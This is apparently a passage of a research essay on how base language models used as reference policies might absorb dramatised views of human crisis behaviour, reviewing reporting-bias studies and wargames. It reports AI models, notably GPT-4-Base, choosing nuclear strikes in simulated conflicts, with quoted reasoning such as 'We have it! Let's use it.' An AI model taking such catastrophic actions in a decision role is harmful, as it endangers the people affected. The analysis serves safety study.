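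### Different errors have different effects

A wrong picture of people can affect how a system acts when it plays the part of the person deciding, and what it expects of others when it has to plan around them.

A model can sometimes behave better if it has learned an inaccurate picture of how people behave. Suppose a ship's owner puts a model in charge of an evacuation. A model that learned from stories about the *Titanic* may put the most vulnerable passengers first and stay at its post until the end, while one that learned from accurate records may act more like real crews, who survived more often than their passengers. Most people would prefer the model that learned from the stories. A reference policy has to make catastrophic acts unlikely, and in this case an overly favorable view of people would help.

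The same error does harm when the system makes plans that depend on other people. If it predicts that crew members will give up their own places, it may assign too few people to help the passengers. Expecting people to behave worse than they do is also harmful. Tierney and colleagues note that fear of panic can lead officials to delay warnings or withhold information, and that fear of looting can divert police and soldiers from helping victims.

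An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without any violent intention. Suppose a system is designed to save as many lives as possible. A warning about a failing dam would save 40 lives, but a panic would kill 100 people. If the probability of panic is 1%, the expected loss from panic is one life, and the system should issue the warning. If it has learned from disaster films that the probability is 50%, it will calculate an expected loss of 50 lives and withhold the warning.

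### How much fiction and news the training text contains

Whether a model absorbs any of this depends first on its training text, and novels are a small part of that text for most language models. Books supplied 4.5% of the training mixture for Meta's first LLaMA model. If about a third of them were fiction, as in Alex Reisner's count, that fiction made up roughly 1.5% of the mixture. The Pile, an open collection released in 2020, gave about 12% of its weight to the same large set of pirated books, which would put their fiction at about 4%. Both estimates leave out fiction on web pages, such as fan fiction, plot summaries and film scripts.

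A share of 1.5% or 4% sounds too small to matter. But for behaviour in a crisis, the relevant share is the proportion of fiction among texts about that kind of crisis, and this can be far higher. Suppose that 2% of a collection's pages are fiction. Suppose also that one page of fiction in 100 shows somebody deciding whether to use armed force, compared with one page in 10,000 of everything else. Fiction then supplies

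(0.02 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0001) ≈ 67%

of the pages about such decisions. Removing half of the fiction from the collection would only lower this to about 50%.

This is consistent with Wettig and colleagues' finding that a web page's topic is a weak predictor of its format, because they measured an average across 24 broad topics. In the example, about three pages in 10,000 concern a decision to use force. A topic that small can consist mostly of fiction and hardly change the average.

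News adds to the problem because it is factual but selective. When a prompt reads as a factual report, the genre formula gives less weight to novels, but it would count the Katrina coverage as evidence about how people behave. Filtering the training text by format alone would keep such reports, and favouring established newspapers might give them more weight.

Nobody outside the companies knows these proportions for the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish how much fiction or news they train on, how often they repeat each document in training, or which documents their filters remove. Even the companies may not know how much of their text about a particular kind of crisis is fiction, unless someone has checked. Outsiders can measure these proportions in public collections, but the results would apply only to models trained on those collections.

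### Reporting bias in small and large models

A model could in principle correct for the selection in its training text. Most adults have read about far more murders than they have witnessed, and they still know that murder is rare. Researchers have tested whether language models make a similar correction, but on much simpler facts.

Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme observed in 2013 that writers leave out what every reader would assume and write a lot about what is unusual. In their counts, "murdered" came up more often than "breathed". *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) repeats another example from the 2013 work, that motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes but news reports mention plane crashes far more often. A program that estimated the danger of each by counting mentions would get the order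 wrong.

Colour is convenient for testing this because people can easily supply the right answers. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects have each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with text. In Google's collection of digitised books, the phrase "green banana" is about 4.3 times as frequent as "yellow banana", because writers rarely need to say that a banana is yellow. The colour mentioned most often in books was correct for only 43.9% of objects with one typical colour.

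Small language models did no better than this. RoBERTa, one of the best of its time, named the right colour for 42.9% of the same objects, and GPT-2 for 40.4%. Paik and colleagues found that the models' answers matched the colours mentioned in text more closely than the colours people reported. Zhang and colleagues extended the tests to shape, material and size. They found that larger models did no better, though all the models were small by later standards. Models also trained on images did better, but still showed some reporting bias.

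Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) got different results with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* They tested versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM with up to 540 billion parameters. They gave the models the words "It is known that most", followed by the name of an object, and compared the probabilities of 11 colours as the next word. After five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 named the right colour for 82.3% of the objects with one typical colour, and the largest PaLM for 80.8%. Liu and colleagues looked closely at ten errors PaLM made. Only one was a clear mistake, that picnic baskets are red, and the others seemed to come from ambiguous questions or the way the dataset was built.

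The results without worked examples are more relevant to a reference policy. The next table gives rank correlations across all 521 objects, where 1 means the model put the colours in the same order.

| Model and prompt | Correlation with people's judgements | Correlation with counts from books |
|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, no examples | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Largest GPT-3, five examples | 0.62 | 0.56 |
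| Largest PaLM, no examples | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Largest PaLM, five examples | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Without examples, both models matched the books more closely than they matched people. With five examples, they matched people more closely. The weights were the same in both cases, so the models had apparently learned something close to the true colours but didn't always use it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the word "most" may also help. A writer who mentions a green banana rarely adds that most bananas are green, so a model that has learned how people use "most" can distinguish what is typical from what is often mentioned.

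These models are all old now, and a current model would presumably find the test easy. But the improvement may not carry over to crises. Children's books, encyclopedias and recipes often mention the colour of a banana, so a large model has plenty of evidence to set against the misleading phrase counts. Disaster researchers have similarly published corrections to misleading accounts of panic in earthquakes. There may be no reliable text, however, on what share of officers fire on an ambiguous warning, and a larger model can't learn a rate that its training text gives it no way to infer.

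### Unlikely events compared with impossible ones

Colours are also simpler than events. In *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues tested whether models assign higher probability to likely events than to unlikely ones. They recorded how often a model scored the more plausible of two nearly identical sentences higher. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

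The five language models nearly always scored a possible sentence, such as "The teacher bought the laptop", above an impossible one, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". They averaged 0.96 on such pairs, and people scored 1.0. When one sentence was merely unlikely, as with a boy tutoring his nanny, the models' average fell to 0.78, compared with 0.95 for people. Performance on these pairs improved steadily with model size, but even the largest model, MPT, with 30 billion parameters, reached only 0.84.

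Kauf and colleagues checked two other explanations, and neither fully explained the gap. The first was that the models had trouble working out who did what to whom, since the sentences about unlikely events involved two people, while most of the impossible ones involved a person and an object. But the models also did worse on unlikely events that involved a person and an object, such as an actor winning a battle instead of an award, averaging 0.89 compared with 0.99 for people. The second was word frequency, but those sentences used more common words than the ones about impossible events.

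Almost every important decision in a crisis is a choice between possible events. An officer can fire, wait or telephone headquarters, and grammar and physics rule out none of them. The tests therefore found the models weakest at the kind of judgement that a reference policy for crises needs. Even a perfect score would not be enough, because it would show only that the model ranked waiting above firing, whether it gave firing a probability of 40% or one in a million.

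Kauf and colleagues also found that a sentence's probability depends on factors other than the event's plausibility, such as how common the words are. This could matter for violent acts because English has short stock phrases for them, such as "he opened fire", while there are many different ways to write that an officer waited and asked for a second reading. A model may give the stock phrase a higher probability than any one description of waiting, even if it gives waiting more probability in total. Comparing single sentences would then overstate how violent the model is.

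Like the colour tests, the event tests used models that are now several generations old, and they deliberately excluded models with post-training. The results don't show how well a base model from 2026 ranks likely and unlikely events. Larger models did better in both sets of tests, so a current model should do much better, at least on everyday events that many people have written about.

### Knowing a rate and continuing a scene

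Even a model that has learned every true rate wouldn't necessarily reproduce those rates in its text. A base model that predicts the digitised books perfectly should have learned that most bananas are yellow. But in a passage like those in the books, if the word before "banana" must be "green" or "yellow", it should still generate "green" about 81% of the time. Training would correct a switch to "yellow", just as it would correct a model of thrillers if its fictional officers fired their guns as rarely as real officers do.

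The same applies to people. Papers on disaster myths are freely available online, so a large model has probably been trained on some of them. If someone asks it whether people panic in earthquakes, it will probably answer that they rarely do. If someone gives it the first page of a disaster film script, an accurate prediction has the crowd screaming and trampling each other, because such scripts usually continue that way. More training would improve both the answer and the imitation of the script.

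This limits what we can learn by questioning a model. A KL penalty uses the probability that the reference gives to each piece of text the trained policy writes, such as a launch command at the end of a tense exchange of messages. If the exchange reads like a thriller, the command may have a high probability, even though the model would answer correctly, if asked, that real officers hardly ever send one. So a developer who asks a base model how often officers fire on ambiguous warnings can't conclude from a sober answer that the model is a cautious reference.

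A model that reasons in writing before it acts may be able to connect what it knows about false alarms to what it does. If it first writes that most such warnings are false, that sentence becomes part of the text it is continuing and should make waiting more likely. The size of this effect depends on the kind of text the context resembles. In a duty log, the next line is probably a request for a second reading. In a thriller, the commander often overrules the officer who points out that most alarms are false, so the same sentence may do less to make waiting likely.

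## A base model in a simulated war

The earlier calculations used a 7% chance that a dramatised reference policy would commit a catastrophic act. That figure comes from a wargame, a simulated conflict in which players decide what each side does. Language models, one of them a base model, played every side in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). This wargame still seems to be the most direct test of a base model in command of nuclear weapons.

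### The game

Rivera and colleagues simulated eight nations, named after colours and loosely based on real countries. Red, for example, refuses to recognise Pink's independence, and Orange wants to regain its historic territory by any means. In each simulation, a single language model played all eight nations. On each of 14 days, each nation could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions from a fixed list of 27, which ranged from waiting and trade talks to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 then wrote a summary of the consequences, which went into every nation's prompt for the next day.

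The game had three openings: a neutral one with no prior event, one in which Orange had just invaded Purple, and one in which Blue had accused Green of a cyberattack. Rivera and colleagues ran each opening ten times with each of five models, for a total of 150 simulations. Four of the models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 Chat) had been through post-training, but GPT-4-Base had not.

They scored each action by its severity.

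| Severity | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | start peace negotiations | −2 |
| Status quo | wait | 0 |
| Posturing | increase military capacities | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | impose trade restrictions | 12 |
| Violent escalation | invade | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | launch a tactical nuclear strike | 60 |

A nation's escalation score for a day is the sum of the points for its actions. The models never saw the points.

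### What the models chose

These are the results for the neutral opening, with each kind of action as a share of all the actions a model took.

| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear | Average daily score per nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
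| GPT-4-Base | 11.6% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

Nuclear actions also made up 7.1% of the base model's actions after the invasion and 6.7% after the cyberattack. That is about 20 nuclear actions per simulation, or one for every three messages it sent. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 each took no nuclear action in 30 simulations, and the other two post-trained models never averaged more than 0.21%.

GPT-3.5's escalation score was slightly higher than the base model's in all three openings, because the score is a weighted count of actions and GPT-3.5 took about twice as many. Nuclear actions contributed 10.9 of the base model's 19.1 points (20.4 actions × 60 points, divided by 8 nations and 14 days), but only 0.6 of GPT-3.5's 20.9. About half of GPT-3.5's score came from posturing, such as building up forces and forming alliances. Someone choosing a reference policy by the average score would have rated the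 two models about equally dangerous.

The 7% is also a share of actions, not of games. Each nation run by the base model took about 36 actions per game. If each action independently had a 7% chance of being nuclear, a nation would have a 93% chance of using nuclear weapons at least once per game.

### Would random choice give the same result?

Two of the 27 actions are nuclear, so a player choosing uniformly at random would pick a nuclear action 7.4% of the time, almost exactly the base model's rate. Rivera and colleagues describe the base model's choices as "much closer to even" than those of the other models. GPT-4-Base may therefore have had no particular leaning towards nuclear war and just been picking entries from a list.

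The other categories don't fit this explanation so well.

| Kind of action | Entries on the list | Uniform random choice | GPT-4-Base, neutral opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 2 | 7.4% | 7.1% |
| Violent escalation | 4 | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Non-violent escalation | 6 | 22.2% | 11.6% |
| Everything else | 15 | 55.6% | 75.7% |

The base model chose invasions, blockades and other conventional attacks less than half as often as a random player would. A model that picked at random 38% of the time and otherwise never acted violently would match the base model's rate of conventional violence, but its nuclear rate would be only 2.8%. On this rough calculation, random choice accounts for less than half of the base model's nuclear actions.

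The comparison also depends on which nations could launch nuclear weapons. In an example prompt, five of the eight nations have them. If only those five could choose the nuclear actions, uniform choice would give 4.6%. But other nations could acquire nuclear weapons during the game, which would push the figure back towards 7.4%.

The rise in the escalation score over time is further evidence that GPT-4-Base wasn't playing purely at random. A player that chose uniformly at random and took as many actions as the base model would score about 30 every day. GPT-4-Base scored between 6 and 11 on the first day, depending on the opening, and between 26 and 32 on the last. Summaries full of attacks may have made further attacks the likely continuation, as in the earlier example where one violent act shifts a model's prediction of the genre. Or the longer and more chaotic prompts may have made the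 model worse at following the task.

However, the nuclear rate stayed near 7% whether the simulation opened in peace or with an invasion. Real governments, and most novelists, would presumably treat those situations differently, so the steady rate suggests that the situation had little effect on the base model's choices.

The base model could have favoured nuclear attacks over conventional ones because of their position on the list. The two nuclear actions come last in the published prompts, and models often favour certain positions or labels. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models without instruction tuning are biased towards answers labelled A. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) describes ten models that gave almost only one letter when the options had a fixed order. After shuffling,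 they chose A, B, C and D about equally often, so they had been following the order rather than the content. Rivera and colleagues' players had to write out the name of an action, which may produce a different bias, but shuffling the list would have been an easy way to check whether position mattered.

### The prompt, the format and the sampling

GPT-4-Base could read less text at once than the other models, so Rivera and colleagues left the record of past actions out of its prompt and kept only the summaries of consequences. They tested the same omission on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 and found no significant change in the average score. This is only partly reassuring, because a post-trained model follows instructions without examples, whereas a base model relies heavily on the pattern of the text so far. In the colour tests, five worked examples were enough to move large models from the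 frequencies in books towards the truth. A list of past actions might similarly have shown the base model what a normal day's decisions look like.

GPT-4-Base had trouble with the required format. The prompt asked for private reasoning and then a list of actions, all in JSON, a notation for structured data. The model sometimes filled the reasoning field with nonsense syllables, "N/A", or a copy of the instruction. The reasoning step was supposed to make the choice of action more considered, but it can't have helped much in these cases.

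Sampling settings also affect the results. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports a rerun of the neutral opening with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the model's average score from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear actions.

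But temperature can't fully explain the base model's behaviour, because GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 also ran at a temperature of 1. The same temperature may still produce more variety in a base model, since post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer responses. Results at a temperature of 1 are also useful for judging a reference policy, because a KL penalty normally uses the reference's probabilities as they are.

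Elbaum and Panter's results also suggest that learning to follow instructions may remove most of the nuclear actions, even without much training against harm. They chose Mistral because it had little safety training, and expected it to escalate quickly. At a temperature of 1, its nations averaged 0.08 nuclear actions out of 32, or 0.25%, close to GPT-3.5's rate. The comparison is loose because Mistral is a different and much smaller model. Still, the result complicates the usual reading of the experiment. The policy brief *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, 2024) treats the base model's lack of reinforcement learning from human feedback as important, and describes that training as a safety technique.

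The cause affects what a developer should do about the 7%. If a training run used GPT-4-Base as its reference and prompts like these, the penalty would depend on the model's actual probabilities, whether they came from thrillers or from confusion. An instruction-tuned reference should largely solve the problem if the cause is confusion, but a learned expectation that crises end in war could survive instruction tuning, especially if none of the worked examples involved a crisis.

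### Fiction, news and the study of war

Rivera and colleagues hypothesize that their models may have learned a bias toward escalation from research on international relations, which is mostly about how nations escalate rather than how they de-escalate. They note that people in similar wargames and in real crises tend to be more cautious than the models, and that the hypothesis still needs testing.

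A bias learned from writing about escalation seems to fit GPT-3.5 better than the base model. Playing Red, GPT-3.5 justified a full nuclear attack as a way to neutralise Purple's new nuclear weapons and establish dominance in the region, which does sound like a textbook on first strikes. The base model's reasons don't. After noting that many countries have nuclear weapons, it gave as one reason, "We have it! Let's use it." We would also expect a model with this bias to escalate through conventional attacks before using nuclear weapons. Conventional attacks made up a larger share of GPT-4-Base's actions than of any other model's, but it made even more nuclear attacks. GPT-4, which presumably learned from much the same literature, used no nuclear weapons at all. Either post-training suppressed the bias in GPT-4, or the bias wasn't what drove GPT-4-Base.

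On one turn, the base model's reasoning was the opening text of *Star Wars*, and on another it addressed Morpheus, a character in *The Matrix*. It then chose a defence agreement and peace negotiations in the first case, and arbitration and intelligence sharing in the second. The published reasons for its nuclear attacks, one of which was a wish for world peace, contain no obvious trace of a story. These are a handful of selected examples, and Rivera and colleagues warn that a model's stated reason probably doesn't explain its choice. The examples show that the base model could produce fiction while making a military decision, but they don't show a link between fiction and violence.

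The prompt resembles a game more than a novel or a newspaper. It has nations called Purple and Orange, ratings out of ten for aggression and willingness to use force, and a running tally of resources. In a strategy game, launching a nuclear weapon is an ordinary move that hurts nobody. The prompt also describes the nations as "AI-controlled", so the base model may have been predicting an AI's choices rather than a human leader's.

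Testing whether novels or news caused the nuclear actions would require changing the training text, or at least presenting the same decision in different genres. Rivera and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt, including telling the model that the game was only a simulation, but they ran them on three post-trained models and not on GPT-4-Base. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can give a catastrophic act a high probability in a high-stakes role, but not that drama in the training text is the reason.

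A later experiment comes closer to varying the text a model draws on. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether a language's cultural associations can make models more restrained. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Weaker safety training in Japanese would probably have made them recommend it more often, so the result is some evidence that what people have written about nuclear weapons in a language affects the decision. But changing the language also changes other things, and the result doesn't separate the effect of fiction from that of history or journalism.

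### Wargames with experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) includes a human comparison, which Rivera and colleagues' study lacked. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, divided them into 48 teams, and gave them a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams facing the same decisions, with 80 games for each set-up.

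There were 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Both the models' and the experts' choices were quite different from random ones. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the experts were often aggressive too. Expert teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second 94% of the time, and those that had tried to de-escalate turned aggressive 65% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 100% and 86%.

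The models also failed to represent different kinds of people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the team did. This is evidence against trying to get safer behaviour by prompting a model to imitate a calm and experienced officer, at least with models of that generation. All three had been through post-training, though, so a base model might respond more strongly to such a description.

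### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times, two of them because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

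These models were clearly not choosing at random. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, so a random player would have picked one on about 27% of its moves. No model picked any in roughly 650 moves.

Payne suggests that Cold War writing on strategy, much of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, may have contributed to the models' escalation. He also considers that models may lack the fear that restrained human leaders, or may simply be calculating what works. The game also gave them reasons to escalate, since every game had a winner and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

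A much larger test found far less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight post-trained models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose among five options in shuffled order. Random choice would have produced nuclear use 20% of the time, but every model chose it in less than 2% of its answers. They threatened nuclear use more often, in 8% to 22% of answers. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrast. One difference is that Payne's players had to respond to an opponent over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision.

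Their results also show that such figures are unstable. When they asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Averaged over the models, 31% of answers advising North Korea threatened or used nuclear weapons, compared with 10% of those advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. In a sample of written answers, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its no-first-use policy. No humans answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether the models were more or less restrained than experts would have been.

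None of these later studies included a base model. All their players had been through post-training, which may have included a great deal of reinforcement learning for completing tasks successfully, so their escalation could come from pretraining, post-training or the design of the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which two AI players with nuclear weapons and a bitter border dispute avoided war for several turns, which surprised the people running it. The paper concludes that the source of AI escalation is unknown. GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 are still the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, and of the two, only the base model used nuclear weapons.

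## Base models compared with records of human decisions

None of the wargame studies compared a base model with people who faced the same decision, but researchers have made that comparison for bargaining, survey answers and a few other kinds of choice. Base models look much better in those comparisons than GPT-4-Base did with nuclear weapons in the wargames.

### Ten thousand decisions in games

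*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of open models on how well they predict 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of game. Each pair consists of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value until they agree. In the persuasion game, which runs for 20 rounds, a seller recommends a product of uncertain quality and the buyer decides whether to buy it. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can leave to deal with someone else. The repeated matrix games were a coordination game and the prisoner's dilemma, each played for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if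 neither does. The opponents were language models, though the players didn't know this for certain.

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave each model a prompt with the rules and the game up to that point, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the allowed answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these probabilities and what people did, which is 1 for a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship. They excluded a pair of models from the comparison on a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the allowed answers, or if both models' correlations were below 0.3.

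| Game | Human decisions | Pairs where the base model did better | Pairs where the post-trained model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons, and their lead was larger among bigger models. Some gaps were wide. In bargaining, for example, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's choices, while the post-trained version had a correlation of −0.27, so it tended to predict acceptance where people refused. Without the filters, base models still won 380 of 480 comparisons.

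But winning a comparison only means predicting better than the other model. Most of the winning correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation in people's choices. Some of the rest is presumably unpredictable for any model.

Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the chat format had put the post-trained models at a disadvantage. Base models won by 5.0 to 1 when both models in a pair received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the post-trained model's chat format, which the base model had never been trained on. Changing the prompt's wording also made little difference. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten versions of the prompt for bargaining and negotiation, including one with an instruction to predict what a participant decided and one with a description of a selfish player.

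Four other versions produced too few usable results. In two of them, the prompt ended in ordinary words instead of a half-finished data field, and the probability base models gave to the allowed answers fell from about 90% to under 10%. So these base models predicted people's decisions well only when the format left them little else to write.

### Where post-trained models predict better

The result reversed when the game had no history, with post-trained models matching human decisions better than base models. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on 2,416 two-player games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. They also won the first round of the bargaining game, 61 to 32. In the first round of negotiation and persuasion, their lead was small enough to be due to chance. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4 in bargaining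 and 56 to 1 in negotiation.

The one-shot result needs some caution because the paper's appendix lists correlations between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model on these games. The paper's rule of discarding pairs in which both models fall below 0.3 would have excluded every pair. The lottery correlations are mostly far higher.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a difference between what people do and what they approve of. Post-training rewards responses that human raters like, such as cooperative and fair ones, so those they dislike become rarer. But people who have been playing for a while bluff, hold grudges and retaliate, and a post-trained model underestimates how often they do. In a lottery or a single round, people have nothing to retaliate for and act more as textbooks recommend. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of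 strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Post-trained models' predictions were closer to this equilibrium than base models' were (0.41 against 0.28).

This account fits most of the results, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of approval. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is mutual betrayal, which raters presumably don't reward. Post-trained models still won on games of that type by 57 to 14, so part of what post-training adds may be skill at working out a problem from its description.

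### Why a higher correlation is not calibration

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 1% probability happen 1% of the time. Correlation doesn't measure this, because multiplying all of a model's probabilities by ten leaves the correlation unchanged.

In an invented example, officers fire in 0.1% of 10,000 calm incidents and 1% of 1,000 tense ones, or 20 times in all. Three models predict their decisions.

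| Model | Probability of firing, calm | Probability of firing, tense | Correlation with the officers | Expected shots if the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.1% | 1% | 0.06 | 20 |
| Dramatised | 1% | 10% | 0.06 | 200 |
| Restrained | 0.002% | 0.001% | −0.06 | 0.2 |

The dramatised model has the same correlation as the accurate one because it ranks the incidents correctly, even though it would fire ten times as often. The restrained model would be by far the safest reference policy, but it has the lowest correlation because it ranks the incidents in the wrong order. Even the accurate model's correlation is only 0.06, because nobody can tell which of the tense incidents will end in a shot. A rule that discards correlations below 0.3 would therefore exclude all three models.

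Under a KL penalty, the tenfold error in tense incidents adds 2.4β to the reward gap needed to suppress firing. Shapira and colleagues report correlations but no test of calibration, so a base model could fit their result whether it accurately predicts how often people retaliate or greatly overestimates it.

### Comparisons with the spread of human answers

Surveys allow a stricter test because researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the share of people who gave each answer. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) did this for American opinion polls. It used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. Giving every answer the same probability gave a distance of 0.178, and a fresh sample of real respondents would give about 0.031.

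Without further training, base models' distances from human answers ranged from 0.173 for a small Llama 2 model to 0.138 for Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between uniform guessing and real people. The chat version of the small Llama 2 model did worse than the base version because it concentrated probability on one answer letter. Training Llama 3 70B on people's answers to 3,229 survey questions reduced its distance to 0.094, correcting much of the error.

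Suh and colleagues also found that, until the survey training, the small base model's predictions didn't change appropriately when the prompt named a group, such as people with a certain level of education. Similarly, the behavior of the post-trained models in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame didn't change with the descriptions of their players. A much larger base model might respond better to such descriptions.

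*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested how well models could predict the answers of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries, using prompts that each described one respondent. The Llama 3.1 70B base model's answers were spread 1.22 times as widely as people's. Instruction tuning reduced this to 0.59 times the human spread and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The base model's answers were closer to the human distribution than those of any other model tested, but it predicted only 50.3% of individual answers correctly. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%.

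Too wide a spread is the more worrying error in a reference policy because it can mean too many extreme answers. However, Ziaei took each model's single most likely answer rather than its probabilities, so the 1.22 measures how much the answers varied between respondents, not the probability the model assigns to rare answers.

Approval by raters may not be the only cause of the narrowing. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that ordinary statistical models trained on survey data also give too narrow a range of answers. When the researchers removed the safety training from two language models, one model's answers became more varied and the other's became less varied.

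*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets that include opinions, moral dilemmas and risky choices. A model scores 0 if it matches people's answers no better than giving every option equal probability would, and 100 if it matches them perfectly. The best base model scored 15.9, and the best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the base models did better on questions that divided people widely, while the instruction-tuned models did better, by as much as 40 points, where people mostly agreed.

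Questions on which people agree seem more relevant to crises. If 99 officers in 100 hold fire, they agree almost completely, and base models did worst relative to instruction-tuned models on questions with such high agreement. But Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models and asked the instruction-tuned models to write down percentages. When they also read token probabilities from the instruction-tuned models, those models' scores fell sharply, many of them far below zero. So instruction-tuned models, like base models, can state a rate correctly without choosing answers at that rate. This mismatch would do no harm in a reference policy if the model put nearly all its probability on holding fire.

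Stating the right rate in the prompt may not help either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models can produce answers at requested rates. Base models came closer than instruction-tuned ones in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, but every base model failed when there were five possible answers.

### Evacuations and obedience

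No published test seems to compare a base model with records of a real emergency. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, using household surveys from three American wildfires. Given a description of a household, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether it left or stayed in 73.8% of cases, but it identified only 31% of those that stayed. In one test on the 2019 Kincade fire, a simple statistical model scored 80% by predicting that everyone would leave, while GPT-4o scored 73%. A model can therefore score well overall while predicting the less common choice poorly.

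Almost half of the households in the test on the 2021 Marshall fire stayed, and GPT-4o identified only 30% of them. Officials usually want people to leave, so the low score could reflect the lean towards approved behaviour that Shapira and colleagues describe, but we can't tell because the test didn't include a base model. The households also described their decisions afterwards and may have misremembered them. When Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 a theory of how people judge danger and a memory of earlier mistakes, it identified 75% of those who stayed.

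Other simulations have not been compared with human behavior. *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026) found that characters with neurotic personalities were more likely to panic during a simulated evacuation, but left comparison with real evacuations to future work. That comparison matters because disaster researchers have rarely observed panic.

In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, an experimenter ordered participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 of 40 continued to the end. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) simulated the experiment in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, and 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end. With only 40 people in the original, 65% and 75% are not reliably different. Aher et al. also tried a new scenario, because the experiment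 is so famous that a model may have learned the result from textbooks.

Later models were very sensitive to the prompt. *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) reports that GPT-4o stopped at shock level 29 on average when given no personality, at about level 34 when the prompt described a very disagreeable person, and at level 6 when it described a very agreeable one. The paper concludes that none of the three models it tested behaved as people with those personalities would.

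### From the laboratory to a crisis

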